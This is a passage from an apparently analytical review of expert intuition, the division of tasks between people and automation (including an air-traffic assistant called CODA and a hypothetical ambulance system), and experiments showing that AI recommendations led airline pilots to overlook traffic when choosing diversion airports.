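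People also tend to remember their successes better than their failures, and an interviewer who asks when experience made a difference will mostly hear about times when it helped. Interviews can therefore miss many errors even when the skill is real. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 babies on a ward develop an infection, and an experienced nurse worries about 60 babies, including 15 of those 20. A nurse who picked 60 babies at random would catch only one or two infections, so this nurse is very skilled. But three out of four of the nurse's alarms are false, and interviews about infections caught early would uncover only the 15 successes.

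Researchers usually choose their experts by reputation, which may reward a confident manner as well as good results. Reputation is also a lower standard than the one sceptics of expert judgement use. Kahneman and Klein point out that an experienced clinician can outperform every novice and still do worse than a simple formula.

Klein and Wright acknowledge that they study tasks with no correct solution, which makes performance hard to evaluate. Without a control group, researchers also cannot tell how often a less experienced person would have made the same choice. Gore and colleagues, who work on naturalistic decision-making themselves, cite a review of decisions in critical incidents that calls for experiments. Realistic simulators have made such experiments more practical.

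The sceptics have little direct evidence about emergencies either. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on biases in emergency care, found only three studies that reported anchoring. Two of these were qualitative, so they share many of the weaknesses of naturalistic research.

### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Kahneman and Klein spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement and found that they agreed about most things. Kahneman's scepticism about expert judgement went back to the Israeli army in the 1950s, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he stayed just as sure after results from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless. Klein's formative experience was with fire commanders whose intuitions worked.

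Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition: a cue brings back something the expert has stored in memory. It follows that people can develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

1. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning that what people can observe has a stable relationship to what happens next.
2. People must have enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

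A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill improves their chances. Long-term political forecasting lacks this regularity, and Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at it than ordinary newspaper readers. Feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

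The same person can meet both conditions in one task and neither in another, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". In 1992 James Shanteau listed occupations in which research had found real expertise, such as test pilots, and others in which experienced people did poorly, such as court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether someone can be trusted with a particular task than whether they are an expert.

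People also cannot rely on how sure they feel. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well information fits together, whatever its quality, so a consistent story can feel convincing even when the evidence for it is weak. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, the interns diagnosed 65 per cent of easy cases correctly but only 40 per cent of difficult ones, while their average confidence rating fell only from 6.3 to 5.4. On difficult cases, differences in the interns' confidence explained only 2 per cent of the variation in their accuracy. Feedback brought confidence closer to accuracy on easy cases, but not on difficult ones.

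*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes a similar experiment with more senior trainees, in which the figure was 3 per cent. These doctors wanted to look something up in 68 per cent of the cases they got wrong and 59 per cent of those they got right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So they were not much better at knowing when they needed help. Fully trained experts may be better judges of their own limits. Klein thinks the experts he studies are less prone to overconfidence, perhaps because their mistakes can hurt them, but the joint paper contains no measurements to support this.

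Kahneman and Klein still differ over how often intuition fails, and over formal methods. When staff resist a decision aid, Kahneman tends to see an obstacle to overcome, and Klein a reason to doubt the aid. They agree that rules do better than people when cues are too weak for people to use consistently, and when cues are so reliable that the main danger is a lapse of attention.

Their conditions can be hard to apply because the paper does not specify how regular an environment has to be or how much practice is enough, and it can take years to learn whether useful cues exist. When Tetlock began studying political forecasters, nobody could be sure what he would find, and getting the answer took about 15 years.

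### A nurse, a fire commander and a forecaster of violence

Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions when they judge whether a baby has an infection. Interviewers identified cues the nurses used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs seen in adults. Researchers then confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital. Nurses also see many babies, and a laboratory test soon shows whether each suspected infection was real. How many false alarms they raise is still unknown, but there is good reason to take an experienced nurse's worry seriously.

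For common fires, a fire commander's judgement meets the conditions for trust, because smoke, heat and the effect of water provide feedback within seconds or minutes. But commanders see few buildings collapse. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a skyscraper fire in which the structure had unexpectedly lost some of its heat shielding, a situation firefighters had had no chance to learn about. Commanders also seldom find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. After an evacuation, for example, nobody knows whether the hoses would have contained the fire.

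Predicting violence meets neither condition. If a psychiatrist or parole officer releases the wrong person, someone may be killed, so the work is safety-critical. But the cues are weak, and any violence may happen months later and somewhere else. Feedback is also one-sided, because a person who stays locked up can't prove the prediction wrong, and a professional who detained every doubtful case might never discover a needless detention. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* pools 31 studies, covering 45,673 judgements, that directly compared structured tools with unaided judgement. The tools' scores predicted violence significantly better. For this task, designers have good reason to start from the score instead of the professional's first impression.

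### Practice for emergencies that hardly ever happen

Designers count on people to adapt to events nobody planned for, but these are the events people have practised least. In commercial flying, improved safety makes this worse. According to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 per million in a recent five-year period. At that rate, a pilot who makes 10,000 flights has about a 1 in 700 chance of being in a fatal accident. Few pilots will learn to handle a disaster from experience, so they depend on simulators.

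Ordinary simulator drills may not teach pilots enough. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on emergencies they had practised in training. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all 18 responded correctly, but that the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways. They had learned how to respond to a known problem but had not practised identifying it.

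Naturalistic researchers can reply that emergencies are seldom new in every respect. A partial match was enough for John Aaron to suggest the right switch on Apollo 12. Klein adds that experts can often tell when a case fits no familiar type. But a partial match was often not enough for the 747 pilots, even though they knew the faults well. The fire chiefs at the oil pumping station knew that the situation was beyond their expertise, and still struggled for two days.

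Varied training can make partial matches more useful. In a flight simulator in the Netherlands, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in an unfamiliar light aeroplane. Half knew what was coming and repeated each failure several times before moving on. The others practised the failures in mixed order and under changing conditions, at first without knowing what would go wrong. All 20 then flew a test in which, without warning, one engine lost power and the rudder became much less effective. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway. In the other group, two landed on the runway and four lost control in the air.

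This strongly supports varied practice, although the groups were small and were tested soon after training. But the researchers found no significant difference between the groups when the surprise was a faulty airspeed indicator, which neither had practised. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how an aeroplane behaves with uneven thrust rather than how to cope with surprises in general. Simulators also reproduce some conditions badly. One pilot quoted in *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* estimated that they recreate illusions of bodily movement only 10 to 15 per cent of the time.

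Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised a cheaper way to practise for unusual events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Trainees read a scenario, rank the options at each decision point and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options, and why. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) reports Hintze's trial with 29 newly promoted fire officers. After a day's training, those who had seen the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts on a final scenario, against 73.6 for the rest. Hintze did not account for the officers' starting scores. In Klein and Borders's own trials, the method raised scores by 28 per cent among Marines and 21 per cent among soldiers, though these scenarios were about dealing with civilians.

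All three trials measured agreement with experts, which is a sensible target where the experts have had good feedback. If nobody on the panel has fought fires after an earthquake, trainees may learn the panel's mistakes. Both Klein and Borders work for ShadowBox, a company named after the method.

A team can also catch a mistake that its leader missed, as a staff member did for the forest-fire commanders who had chosen a risky road. At Kegworth, passengers and some of the cabin crew saw flames coming from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots, who had shut down the right one. Kahneman and Klein both recommend Klein's "premortem", which makes it easier to speak up. Before carrying out a plan, the team imagines that the plan has failed disastrously. Each person spends two minutes writing down why, and then everyone reads out their reasons, starting with the leader.

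The method relies on a 1989 finding that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. This finding is a good reason to use the method before a mission or a major operation, but it is only indirect evidence that a junior crew member will challenge a captain during an emergency, when there is no time to ask each person in turn.

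## Dividing tasks between people and machines, or designing for joint adaptation

If experienced nurses are good at spotting infections and a formula is better at predicting violence, a designer can give each task to whichever does it better. Engineers call this function allocation and have planned work with machines this way since the mid-twentieth century. Some researchers think this is the wrong starting point, because nobody can know in advance whether a person or a machine will be better placed to do a task once conditions change. They would rather treat people and machines as one system and design it so that it can reorganise itself.

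### The case for a clear division

In a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, the American psychologist Paul Fitts set out the classic form of function allocation, which breaks the work into functions and asks whether a person or a machine should perform each one. He listed people as better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement, and machines as better at reacting quickly, calculating and repeating a routine without tiring. Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

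In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank added degrees between "person" and "machine". Their levels of automation, in the version most researchers now use, run roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything.
2. The machine offers a full set of options.
3. The machine narrows the options to a few.
4. The machine suggests one option.
5. The machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
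6. The machine gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The machine acts, then informs the person.
8. The machine acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The machine acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
10. The machine decides and acts without the person.

Near the top of the scale, the person's job becomes supervisory control, which means setting the machine's goals, watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

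A clear division of tasks has practical advantages. At level 5 the machine cannot act without approval, so after an accident investigators can determine who approved each action. Engineers can test the machine's share of the work against a written requirement. Regulators also need to know what they are certifying, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to document how a system divides tasks between the AI and its operator. The proof that a simulated car would not hit the car ahead also depended on a list of what the driver and the automation could each do.

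### Explicit rules for air traffic control

Seventy-five years after Fitts's report, air traffic control provides a good example. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe the COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA), a European research prototype that takes over routine tasks when controllers are busy. It has three modes. In Manual, the assistant only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it proposes to take over a task and waits for approval, which is level 5 on the scale. In Proactive-Strong, it announces that it is taking over a task and gives the controller a short time to veto, which is level 6.

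CODA may take a task only if the task meets five conditions:

1. It does not create, change or replace a clearance that keeps aircraft apart or is otherwise critical to safety.
2. It has no direct, immediate effect on the distance between aircraft.
3. Its duration and consequences are limited.
4. The controller can see it, interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it.
5. Nothing in the current traffic or communications makes it unclear whether handing it over is appropriate.

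Whether CODA may help with an action therefore depends on the action's purpose. CODA may help with a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but the controller is responsible for speed changes that keep two aircraft apart and for every flight in a suspected conflict.

The rules for changing mode are just as explicit. CODA rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and for the near future. The score for each is

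S = (weight of now × rating now) + (weight of forecast × forecast rating),

and the highest of the three scores determines the mode. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and CODA moves from Manual to Proactive-Light at 2.3 but returns to Manual only at 1.9. If traffic is medium now and the forecast is high, its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, and CODA starts proposing tasks. If the forecast then drops to medium, the score falls to 2.0 and the mode stays the same. The gap between the thresholds, together with a minimum waiting time, stops the assistant from switching back and forth.

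The assistant is easier to inspect than most systems that adapt to their users. It uses three ratings for the present and three for the near future, each with three possible values, so engineers could check all 3⁶ = 729 combinations. The project also condensed these combinations into a short tree of if-then rules, so the assistant can give a reason for each change, such as high traffic.

However, one of CODA's safeguards could leave the controller with less help at the busiest moment. CODA estimates the controller's mental state from signals such as heart or brain activity, and it may use Proactive-Strong only while that estimate is reliable. If a sensor fails during a rush, the assistant drops back to asking for approval, or to Manual.

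The project developed the design in three workshops with a total of eight expert controllers, all instructors with more than 15 years' experience. Two of them reviewed the final prototype and said its five-second veto window was too short; ten seconds would be better, and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take back any task that CODA had not yet started, and to have about five minutes' notice of mode changes. Controllers repeatedly pointed out that a task's name does not show how critical it is. For example, putting aircraft into a holding pattern may be routine or critical, depending on how many there are.

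That makes the fifth condition the hardest to automate. A controller may be deliberately delaying an instruction to keep several options open, but CODA has no record of this plan and may offer to carry out the instruction. The controller then has to notice the offer and refuse it. Veyrié and colleagues treat refusal as the right response, and it probably is, but it takes attention that CODA was supposed to save. They describe how they designed CODA but do not measure whether it reduces workload or improves safety.

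### The ironies of automation

The best-known criticism of function allocation is "Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem worse. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, pick out three. First, the more advanced the control system, the more depends on its human operator. Second, designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often with little support. Third, a company installs the machine because it is more reliable than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly.

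Dividing tasks by Fitts's list leads to the third irony. Once a reliable machine has taken the other tasks, people are left to watch it for hours, which they do badly. Experiments on levels of automation have found that supervisors have trouble noticing that the automation has failed and then understanding what is wrong, so they have trouble stepping in. Bainbridge also worried that operators would lose the skills they needed to take over.

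Expectations help explain these results, because someone who expects a machine to work has little reason to look for signs of failure. Supervisors also lose the chance to learn by acting. At the plastics factory, an officer watching an automatic hose could have seen the same smoke, but might not have had a prediction to compare it with.

Monitoring automation can sometimes make people more aware of their surroundings. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), a review of automated driving, cites experiments in which drivers knew more about the road with the automation on, probably because steering no longer took up their attention. This can happen when drivers have a reason to stay alert, but designers cannot count on it after many uneventful hours.

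Hollnagel and Dekker take the criticism further than Bainbridge did. They argue that engineers in Fitts's tradition see people as unreliable components and try to make them less variable, although this variability keeps badly designed systems running. In one study they cite, anaesthetic teams found that a new patient monitor did not show blood pressure in a usable way during heart operations. Before each operation, technicians followed a long routine of plugging in cables, assigning labels and rearranging windows. Staff came to call the resulting display the "normal" screen, although the machine never produced it without this setup.

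Hollnagel and Dekker's other main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Hidden software pushed the nose down in two fatal accidents, and Boeing had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training. They say this denied the pilots a chance to extend their skills. They are right, but the case is at least as strong an argument for doing function allocation properly, because pilots cannot supervise a function if nobody has told them the machine performs it.

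Another objection is that people may be unable to judge the suggestions they are supposed to approve or veto. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, by Neelam Naikar and colleagues, points out that chess and Go grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake, at least in the time available. If the best players cannot judge a suggestion, requiring a person to approve it provides little protection, which undermines levels 2 to 6. Naikar and colleagues also argue that AI systems should not be left to act alone, because they make things up. This rules out levels 7 to 10 in unpredictable settings. Better AI would weaken the objection to the higher levels but could well strengthen the objection to the lower ones, because people would find more of the machine's good suggestions hard to follow.

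### Taking turns or steering together

Some of the trouble comes from making people and machines take turns. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished "trading" control, where the person and the computer do the same task at different times, from "sharing" it, where they do it at the same time. Most research on automated driving has assumed trading. One review counted 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over when the car signals them to. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels 28 metres for every second the driver takes to respond.

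In a common form of shared control, the driver holds the wheel while the automation applies gentle turning forces to it, so the driver can feel what the automation is doing and push back. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated in front of their students for ten years whether drivers and automation should share control like this or trade it back and forth, and then published the debate. One side held that sharing keeps drivers involved, so they can catch the automation's errors. The other thought trading would do more to make roads safer, and de Winter had written in 2011 that shared control performed only slightly better than driving by hand. The three eventually agreed that trading works better in simple surroundings and sharing in moderately complex ones. This is a sensible hypothesis, but de Winter and colleagues found only a few studies that had compared the two directly.

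Shared steering makes the division of labour less strict, but it still involves only one person, one machine and one task, while most safety-critical work involves several of each.

### People and machines as one system

Naikar and colleagues draw on three perspectives that start with the whole system.

The first is distributed cognition, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins set out in 1995 after studying navigation aboard a US Navy ship. Ten people used charts and instruments to work out the ship's position together. Hutchins concluded that the thinking took place across the group and its tools. A designer who looked only at one navigator and one instrument would miss much of how the crew found the ship's position.

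Erik Hollnagel and David Woods treat people and machines working together as a "joint cognitive system" and focus on what they achieve together rather than how they communicate. They would judge a driver and a car's automation, for example, by whether the two together reach their goals and stay in control when something unexpected happens. A machine that performs well in tests could fail by this standard if its user cannot recover from its errors.

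In self-organisation, new patterns of work arise from people's local actions, without a central plan. Researchers studying American aircraft carriers in the 1980s found that the formal hierarchy was strict. During complicated flying operations, it gave way, without anyone scheduling the change, to a flatter arrangement in which junior sailors could make critical decisions because there was no time to consult anyone senior. In a study of a large fire department, most of the firefighters interviewed said they had broken standard procedures to achieve the department's wider goals. One described crews aiming hoses towards each other during a rescue, which is against the rules because one crew can drive the fire onto the other.

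Improvised arrangements can work badly. Researchers who studied Swedish crisis teams found that people who stepped into unfamiliar roles sometimes did the work less well than specialists would have, though the teams preferred this to leaving it undone. As with Rasmussen's drift towards the edge, the same freedom can lead to a rescue or an accident. The argument for self-organisation is that people in a fast-changing emergency often can't plan everything beforehand or wait for orders.

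CODA also changes who does what, but its designers chose the triggers and the possible changes in advance. Naikar and colleagues want to let arrangements emerge that no designer had listed.

### Mapping what the work allows

Designers cannot draw up a plan for something that is supposed to emerge. They can, however, map the limits within which it has to happen, and cognitive work analysis is a framework for doing so. Jens Rasmussen and colleagues developed it, and Kim Vicente extended it in 1999. It has five parts, or "dimensions", which would look something like this for an ambulance service:

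1. *Work domain analysis* covers what the service is for and what it has to work with, including vehicles, crews, roads, hospitals and the value it places on speed and fairness. These hold for any emergency, including one that nobody has foreseen.
2. *Activity analysis* covers what has to happen in situations that recur, such as ranking emergencies, assigning ambulances and choosing routes. Analysts can write this as questions, such as "What is going on?" and "What are the options?", without saying who answers them.
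3. *Strategies analysis* covers the different ways of doing each activity. A busy dispatcher may send the first suitable ambulance that comes to mind. Comparing every ambulance with every call would take a person too long, but a machine could do it.
4. *Social organisation and cooperation analysis* covers who could do each part of the work.
5. *Actor competencies analysis* covers the abilities that each person or machine would need, from practised physical skills to following rules and reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

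Fitts began by comparing people with machines. In this method, the analyst does not distinguish between them until the fourth step, so that habits formed with today's equipment do not limit the design. Hutchins recorded in detail how sailors fixed their position, but his record would have been a poor basis for a new system because the work changed completely when the ship's gyrocompass failed.

The diagram of work organisation possibilities belongs to the fourth step. Naikar and B. Elix introduced it in 2016 because the standard method determined who did what only for recurring situations. Analysts use it to ask who could do each activity, and they rule someone out only for a definite reason, such as lacking the necessary information or skill.

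In an invented example, a dispatcher, a driver and a machine share four activities: ranking emergencies, assigning ambulances, planning the route and driving. The dispatcher, the machine or both could rank emergencies, which gives three possibilities, and the same three apply to assigning ambulances. Any one or more of the three actors could plan the route, which gives seven. Only the driver can drive. That makes 3 × 3 × 7 × 1 = 63 possible arrangements. Conventional function allocation would choose one, whereas a designer aiming for joint adaptation tries to give each actor the information and controls to take part in any of them.

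### An ambulance service that nobody has built

Naikar and colleagues illustrate the approach with an example of an ambulance service. They based the example on earlier studies of dispatch centres, but the AI system and the events are hypothetical.

Two calls come in, one for a broken leg and one for a heart attack. The machine assigns the nearest ambulance with first-aid staff to the broken leg, and the nearest one whose crew can perform CPR to the heart attack. A dispatcher notices that the first-aid ambulance is closer to the heart-attack patient than the CPR ambulance is, and on a quiet day sends both there so that the first-aid crew can do what it can until the other arrives.

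Then a major accident injures hundreds of people, some with an unfamiliar kind of chemical burn. The dispatchers consult medical staff and start sending particular crews and supplies to the burns patients. The machine keeps assigning ambulances to ordinary calls by its usual criteria, adjusting to the dispatchers' choices. Each side's decisions affect what the other does next.

On another call, described by Naikar and colleagues, the machine plans the fastest route. A dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a blocked road and suggests a detour to the driver. When the driver reaches the blockage, he or she gets round it by crossing a golf course, and the machine calculates a new route from there. At least three people and a machine have planned the journey.

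Much of this would also work under ordinary function allocation. A level 5 system with an override would let the dispatcher send both ambulances, and any car navigation system recalculates after a wrong turn. The major accident is a better argument for joint adaptation. The machine has to treat some ambulances as unavailable, for reasons that may not be in its records, and still help with the rest. A simple approve-or-reject button would not let dispatchers enter that information.

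The example also presents improvisation favorably, because every improvised step succeeds. The ambulance could have sunk into wet grass on the golf course, or the patient with the broken leg could have been bleeding internally while both crews were elsewhere. Two dispatchers could have redirected the same vehicle. A designer would need to know how the system might recover from such mistakes, which the example does not show.

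### Testing, blame and evidence

Certification is probably the hardest practical problem for joint adaptation. With 63 possible arrangements, there are 63 × 62 = 3,906 changes from one to another, and a fault might appear in only a few. A real ambulance service would have many more people and activities than the invented one, so testing every arrangement would be infeasible. CODA, by contrast, has three modes and four permitted changes between them, although individual tasks can also be reassigned within a mode.

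Engineers could instead try to certify the limits, for example by proving that the machine can never leave a district without an ambulance, whoever is assigning vehicles. This would fit well with cognitive work analysis, which is a method for finding limits. Certification works only for limits that someone can state precisely, and "send help to the patient who needs it most" is much harder to verify than "keep one ambulance in each district". The European agency's guidance includes a category, Level 2B, for AI that can change strategies and reallocate tasks with its user in real time. Veyrié and colleagues say that CODA is not yet a mature system of this kind.

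Responsibility is also harder to assign. If the ambulance had become stuck and the patient had died, the family could reasonably ask who chose the route. The dispatcher suggested one detour, the driver took another, and the machine gave directions from the golf course. Human teams partly solve this problem by letting tasks move between people while one named person remains answerable for the work. The carriers kept their formal hierarchy even while junior sailors were making the decisions. But this can leave a supervisor answerable for a decision that a machine and a colleague made together in seconds, without the supervisor ever seeing it.

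There is also little direct evidence. Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet demonstrated cognitive work analysis as a way of designing self-organising systems of people and AI, and concede that researchers have struggled to turn the idea of joint cognitive systems into designs. They rely instead on related successes. In experiments, people performed better with displays based on some of the framework's ideas than with conventional ones, and designers have used parts of it to plan crews for military surveillance aircraft. These results are a good reason to try the method with AI, but designers would have to build into a machine the ability to notice that a colleague is overloaded and step in, which human crew members already have.

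The method also takes a great deal of effort. Looking back on their detailed analysis for a military aircraft, Naikar and colleagues suspect that the final design depended more on a broad understanding of the work than on the details. If so, a less detailed analysis might do as well, though they acknowledge that their understanding may have come from working through the details.

### Tool or teammate

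Researchers also disagree about whether a machine that adapts along with people is still a tool. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the argument back to two computing pioneers of the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague that would cooperate in making decisions, while Douglas Engelbart saw it as a way to extend people's abilities. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman now sides with Engelbart, arguing for "supertools" that leave people in control and responsible. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on the question, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025).

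Naikar and colleagues leave open whether function allocation goes with seeing machines as tools and joint adaptation with seeing them as teammates. They use "collaborative" to mean that people and machines solve problems together, without attributing human qualities to the machine. A dispatcher could work with their hypothetical ambulance system while thinking of it as a tool, like a very good map.

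The choice affects what happens when the person and the machine disagree. In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) propose that people who see an AI as a tool treat a disagreement as a technical matter. If the machine recommends a different ambulance, the dispatcher wants to know which factors it used and how it weighted them, which a designer can show on the screen. People who see the AI as a teammate may instead feel that it is being unhelpful or overstepping its role. Matthews and colleagues think such a system needs to converse with the person so that it can explain its view of the situation and find out what the person is trying to do. They call their theory preliminary because there is little evidence yet about this second kind of disagreement.

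CODA can't tell when a controller is holding back an instruction on purpose. Conversation might help, because the assistant could ask. But answering takes time, and the controllers in the workshops did not want to spend time checking on the assistant. A button marked "leave this one to me" would solve the same problem without requiring the assistant to act as a teammate.

Calling an AI a teammate does not reliably make people more willing to accept it. *What's in a Name?* (2026) reports a survey of 751 employees and two experiments with written scenarios. Employees who already saw their AI as a teammate were more willing to accept it. When the researchers applied the label themselves, it led people to attribute more of a mind to the AI, which was associated with greater acceptance. After the researchers controlled for this, the label reduced acceptance on some measures. They suggest "support"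 as a safer word for today's systems. These studies measured only acceptance, and in safety-critical work, accepting an AI too readily can be dangerous.

A designer can settle most of what matters without deciding whether to call the machine a tool or a teammate. These decisions include whether the machine may start an action by itself, whether the person can change its goals partway through, which of them must flag a disagreement, and who is accountable for the result. If the machine can only make suggestions, calling it a teammate does not give its user any more help in adapting.

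Many of the machines that researchers call teammates are of this kind. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 papers describing 54 experiments on human-AI teams and found that the term covered five types of team. Most of the papers paired one person with one AI, and games were the most common setting. The AI had an advisory role in 32 experiments and a managing role in two. In 18, the person's job included accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation. According to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), nearly half of this research concerns an assistant that acts only after the user initiates the work. That is about level 4 or 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, so much of the research on "teams" has tested a division of labour that the scale already described.

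## Experiments on AI advice and on support for the expert's own reasoning

Recommendation-centred support gives the user a finished answer to accept or reject, while continuous support aids the user's own reasoning from the start of a task, before any choice has to be made. Klein and colleagues predicted in 1988 that, under time pressure, people would benefit more from help in understanding the situation than from a list of options. Few experiments have compared the two kinds of support with professionals doing their own work. The most useful one, from Munich, involved airline pilots.

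### Pilots choosing where to land

A diversion is a flight that cannot reach its planned destination and has to land elsewhere. Zhang, Storath and colleagues describe a bad one in *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023). The landing gear of a Hapag-Lloyd airliner did not fully retract after take-off from Crete, so the aeroplane burned more fuel than usual. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The aeroplane ran out of fuel and crash-landed short of the runway.

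The researchers showed professional pilots two mock-ups of a diversion aid and asked how each would fit their work. One ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set, and the other only pointed out facts the pilot should know. The pilots said they would not trust such a tool blindly, but they also rejected stopping in an emergency to work out whether to trust it. They said they prepare for diversions all the time, keeping track of the airports around them and having a plan B ready even during an uneventful flight. In doing so, they form the kind of expectation that fire commanders do, about an emergency that has not happened yet. This suggested that an aid could be useful long before anything went wrong.

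Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested the idea with 32 pilots from four German airlines. Each pilot flew three flights alone in a simulator, thinking aloud, with a tablet that listed the surrounding airports and their weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

- *Plain table.* The list appeared only after the emergency began, with no AI.
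- *Recommendations.* The list also appeared only after the emergency began, but the software ranked the airports and marked up to three as the best. It scored each airport with a weighted sum, much like the one in the decision-event picture of the fire commander.
- *Continuous support.* The list was available from the start of the flight. The software highlighted possible problems in yellow or red, adjusted these hints to the type of emergency, and never recommended an airport.
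- *Both.* Pilots had the hints during normal flight and recommendations once the emergency began.

The most revealing flight was to Hamburg, where a power cut closed the airport about an hour before the scheduled landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but every other aeroplane bound for Hamburg also had to divert, and Hanover was filling up. The software had no information about traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what the table showed.

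| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The researchers counted it as overreliance when a pilot chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. Only the group with recommendations did significantly worse than the group with the plain table (p = 0.02). The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought about traffic had both set the recommendations aside and reasoned for themselves.

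This is fairly good evidence that a recommendation can stop experts from thinking of something the software leaves out. It is much weaker evidence that continuous support prevents this. By the same kind of statistical test, chance alone would produce a gap as large as six against four about 30 per cent of the time. Pilots using the plain table also did at least as well as those using any version with AI, but the table's single failure makes it look better than it was, since two of its pilots avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer.

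The hints themselves also influenced the pilots. The runways at Berlin were slightly wet, and the software marked this in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runways or did not mention them. Many of the other pilots found the red hard to ignore, even though they knew the runways were safe.

### What preparation was worth

Continuous support looked better on speed. After an engine failure on departure from Geneva, pilots with continuous support chose an airport 99 seconds faster than those with the plain table, and pilots with both kinds of help were 119 seconds faster. Pilots with recommendations alone were 85 seconds faster, a difference that was not quite significant at the 5 per cent level.

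On the second flight, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland. Pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.07). Many of them had already chosen Casablanca for an urgent diversion, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while pilots without a plan had to check it first. This is the study's best evidence about expectations, and it suggests that experts can use a machine's answer more quickly when they have already formed their own judgement.

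A simpler explanation for some of the gain is that pilots with continuous support had been able to study the list during normal flight, before timing began. Timing started only when pilots called up the list or switched it to emergency mode. A group with the plain table from the start of the flight might have been just as fast, but the experiment did not include such a group.

Preparation also helped less when the emergency interrupted it or differed from what the pilots had prepared for. Securing the failed engine took several minutes, during which the aeroplane moved on and the pilots' knowledge of the nearby airports went out of date. Before Hamburg closed, most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing, but after it closed they needed a convenient airport near their destination and had plenty of time to choose one.

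That last detail does not fit the 1988 prediction very well, because recommendations did the most harm on the flight with no time pressure. In the heart-attack scenario, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, with or without AI. This was surprising because four pilots who helped prepare the scenarios had said they would go to Faro or back to Tenerife. Interviews are evidently an imperfect guide to what pilots do in a medical emergency.

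The experiment has other limits. Airliners have two pilots, and the second pilot might have thought of the traffic. The flights came in a fixed order, and the researchers designed the first so that the recommendation would be good and build trust. This is realistic, since such a tool would usually be right, but it means the Hamburg flight measured how pilots treat software they have just had reason to trust.

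The pilots were more interested in the table than in the AI. Thirty of the 32 said its greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they now have to collect from several places. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them, and 11 did not. All accepted the hints, although some complained about particular ones. They mostly asked what a number included, such as whether the final reserve was part of the fuel figure. Only three asked why the software had recommended an airport, the question most research on explaining AI tries to answer.

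### The same comparison with a language model

Both studies of pilots are now old by AI standards. The 2024 software used a formula the researchers had tuned by hand. A current language model might well have mentioned the traffic at Hanover without being asked, but pilots would have had the same difficulty with anything it missed.

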